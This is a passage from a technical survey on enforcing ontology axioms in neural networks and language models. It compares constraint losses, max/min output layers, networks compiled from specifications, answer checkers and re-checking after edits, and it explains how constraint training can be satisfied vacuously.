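|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 45% | 34% | 52.3 |
| Labelled facts | 0.21 | 76% | 10% | 116.9 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 14% | 48% | 62.2 |
| Implication rules | 0.98 | 99% | 1% | 67.2 |
| Both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 76% | 82% | 62.2 |

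After training on implications alone, the language model nearly always gave the same answer to a statement and its denial. The repair would have looked almost perfect in a test that covered only implications. Training on both implication and negation rules gave the best overall balance, but the model still violated about a quarter of the implications whose premise it accepted.

### Why a low loss is not a proof

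For one place and one wording, a loss below ln(4/3), or about 0.288, proves that the place satisfies the axiom at a threshold of 0.5. A violation requires a ≥ 0.5 and b < 0.5, so a(1 − b) is above 0.25 and the loss is above ln(4/3).

But the loss reported during training is an average over many constraints. To rule out a single violation among n constraints, the average has to be below 0.288/n. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, derived 14,005 constraints from their training facts, so their average loss would have to be below about 0.00002. Even an average that low would rule out violations only for the places and question wordings used in training. It is simpler to look at the largest loss or to check each pair of answers directly.

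A penalty may also have little effect. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), networks trained without constraints were less than 70% consistent with the correct rules on seven of 18 tasks. Adding the semantic loss raised the average F1 score by at most 0.02, although the score on sudoku rose by 0.11 to 0.15. *MultiplexNet* (2021) tested a different penalty, DL2, on images sorted into classes and broader superclasses, and it had only a limited effect on how often the constraints held.

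### Output layers that cannot violate a hierarchy

For a class hierarchy, one extra operation at the end of a classifier is enough. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020) describes two versions. One raises the broader class's score to at least that of the narrower class, and the other lowers the narrower class's score to at most that of the broader one:

- City′ = max(City, Capital)
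- Capital′ = min(Capital, City)

With either one, no place can have a higher score for Capital than for City, so Capital ⊑ City holds at every threshold. The proof does not depend on the weights, so it covers every possible input and any size of network. Rounding can't break the constraint either, because max and min return one of their inputs unchanged.

Suppose the axiom is that every capital is a city, and a network gives Canberra 0.85 for Capital and 0.70 for City. The max rule raises City to 0.85, while the min rule lowers Capital to 0.70. If the network gives Ontario 0.8 for Capital and 0.1 for City, max adds a second error by also making Ontario a city, while min removes the error. If a real capital scores high for Capital but low for City, max gives the right result and min the wrong one. Each rule therefore fixes in advance which score to change, without evidence of which one is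 wrong.

Developers can add this operation to a finished network or train the network with it in place. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) does the latter with a "max constraint module", so that the rest of the network can adjust to the correction. A network can also predict the broader class first, then the narrower class given the broader one. The Capital score is then the City score multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed the City score.

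Max and min alone don't enforce disjointness. Setting the lower of the City and Country scores to zero would, but doing this after the max step can leave City at zero while Capital stays high. The order of the operations matters, and a layer for several axioms needs a proof that they all hold at the end. These layers also require an output for each class, which a language model that writes free text does not have.

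### Networks written from a specification

In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee and colleagues fixed each network's design in advance. A language model then turned the written specification into a short Python program that set every weight without training data.

The 15 original networks have between 127 and 194,618 weights, and each proof took about a minute or less. For the card-number checker, the proof followed the running total digit by digit. Many numbers lead to the same total, so 145 cases were enough. Attempting a proof also revealed an error in a network that computes the day of the week. The language model had written the constant 4 instead of 5, which made every date wrong by one day. The corrected network is one of the 12 certified as exact. Of the other three, one computes income tax to within $1.90, and two perform tasks with no exact answer, such as decoding a noisy signal.

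To see whether the method works on new tasks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 specifications with random details and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. They accepted only the first attempt at each.

| Task | Specifications | Certified exact |
|---|---|---|
| Check digits | 10 | 10 |
| Routing tables | 10 | 10 |
| Invented calendars | 5 | 5 |
| Tax schedules | 5 | 0 |

The tax networks were within $0.11 of the right amount at every whole dollar up to $2 million, meeting the $1 limit set in advance. Under the same rules, the open model Qwen3.8-27B passed 23 of the 30 tasks, and 25 when it had more time to reason and could run its code. Most of its failures were on calendars.

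These tasks suit the method because a short rule determines every answer. None of them involves an ontology, and none of the networks is a transformer. One could write a network that looks up the type of each place on a list and certify it by running it on the whole list, but a database would do the same job. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule that stands alone. They also warn that a network that follows an outdated tax schedule would get a certificate just as easily.

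### Checking answers and leaving the weights alone

Many users have no access to the weights. *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (Monti, Kutz and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the language model's answers in a loop instead. A program translates each answer into logic and adds it to the ontology. If a reasoner finds a contradiction, the program picks out a smallest set of conflicting statements, translates them into English and sends them back to the model as an objection. For "Paris is a country", the objection would be that Paris is a city and no city is a country. The paper reports no experiments, and the loop helps only if the model responds sensibly to the objection.

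In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model can add facts to a database only through tools that another language model writes from the ontology. The tools check each fact, for example that a temperature has a valid unit, and return an error message if a check fails. When the system extracted data from 30 chemistry papers, 84.4% of what it extracted was correct and it found 80.8% of what it should have, judged against records that people had prepared. When Zhou and colleagues turned off the checks and error messages, the system found fewer of the steps in each chemical procedure.

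The checks made the records more complete, but about 16% of what the system extracted was still wrong. A reagent can have a valid type and unit and still not be the one in the paper. The checks also depend on tools that a language model wrote, so an error in a tool could cause them to miss a violation.

Enforcing a constraint while a model writes can be slow. Mousavi and Termehchy asked Llama 2 (7B) for sentences containing certain words. With prompts alone, at most 39% of the sentences contained all the words, and each took less than two seconds. A method that blocks any sentence without the required words always succeeded but took about 23 seconds per sentence. Ontology axioms are harder to enforce because a violation may depend on two statements far apart in the text.

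A checker can also miss contradictions between conversations. If a language model calls a town a city in one conversation and a country in another, and the ontology contains no facts about the town, each answer on its own is consistent with the ontology. Calanzone and colleagues similarly note that solvers that correct a language model's answers guarantee consistency within each call but not between calls. To catch such conflicts, the checker has to keep earlier answers and test new ones against them.

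A working checker protects users from contradictions with the ontology whatever the network stores, so output that passes the checker is no evidence about the network. If the network answered at random, fewer answers would get through, but they would still conform. The network may still store Country(paris), and another application without the checker could show it to users. The stored error may also influence answers about other places, which the checker lets through if they don't contradict the ontology. The log of rejected answers provides evidence about the network, but only for the questions that people happened to ask.

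### Checking again after a change

A proof about a network's weights applies only to those weights, so any edit or further training invalidates it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues altered single weights in their certified networks, 567 of the alterations made a network inexact. Testing on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of these (7.4%), while the proof methods were correct on every one.

The check after an edit or retraining should cover all the axioms, since training Llama 2 on implications nearly destroyed its consistency on negation. It should also cover facts that the edit was not meant to change. A model needs a new check when its number format changes, even if nobody has edited the weights. One certified network that finds shortest paths is exact up to a distance of 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, but with 16-bit numbers it is wrong from the first step.

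The max layer is an exception because its guarantee holds after any retraining, as long as the layer stays in place. An output checker also keeps working when developers replace the network, but it needs an update whenever the ontology changes.

### Satisfying the axioms by saying nothing

A network that classifies nothing as a capital satisfies Capital ⊑ City, and one that assigns nothing to any class or relation satisfies all five axioms about capitals. A solver could prove that the second network satisfies them for every possible input, but the network would still be useless.

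Training a network on the axiom that every capital is a city can lower its Capital scores instead of raising its City scores. Suppose the network gives an input a Capital score of a and a City score of b. A small decrease in a raises the probability that the axiom is satisfied by 1 − b times the size of the change, while an equal increase in b raises it by a times the size of the change. Lowering the Capital score is therefore more effective whenever a + b is below 1. For a mountain with a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, it is 9.5 times as effective. Most things in the world are neither capitals nor cities, so the small reductions in their Capital scores add up, and because all inputs share the same weights, the scores of real capitals can fall too.

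*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes a network that recognised colours correctly until it was trained with a rule about blue and circular objects. It then avoided classifying anything as blue, so the rule, which had "blue" as its premise, could never be violated.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a similar problem with handwritten digits. The training data contains no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy the rule by never recognising a 9 in a rotated image, and it then learns nothing about 6.

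A network can also satisfy rules by using the wrong concepts. In another of their tasks, the network learns digits from sums such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If it classifies 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, both sums are still correct. Takemura and Inoue report that tying each network output to one logical statement substantially reduced both problems in their experiments.

Adding known facts to the constraint helps during training. If the constraint includes the fact that Paris is a capital, the network can satisfy the rule that every capital is a city only if it also treats Paris as a city. Calanzone and colleagues trained on implications in this way, but the added facts help only with the places they mention.

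A verifier can detect the problem by reporting how many known capitals the network classifies as capitals, alongside the number of violations. For a proof about all inputs in a region, the solver can also search the region for an input that the network classifies as a capital. If there is none, the proof that every capital is a city is correct but vacuous.
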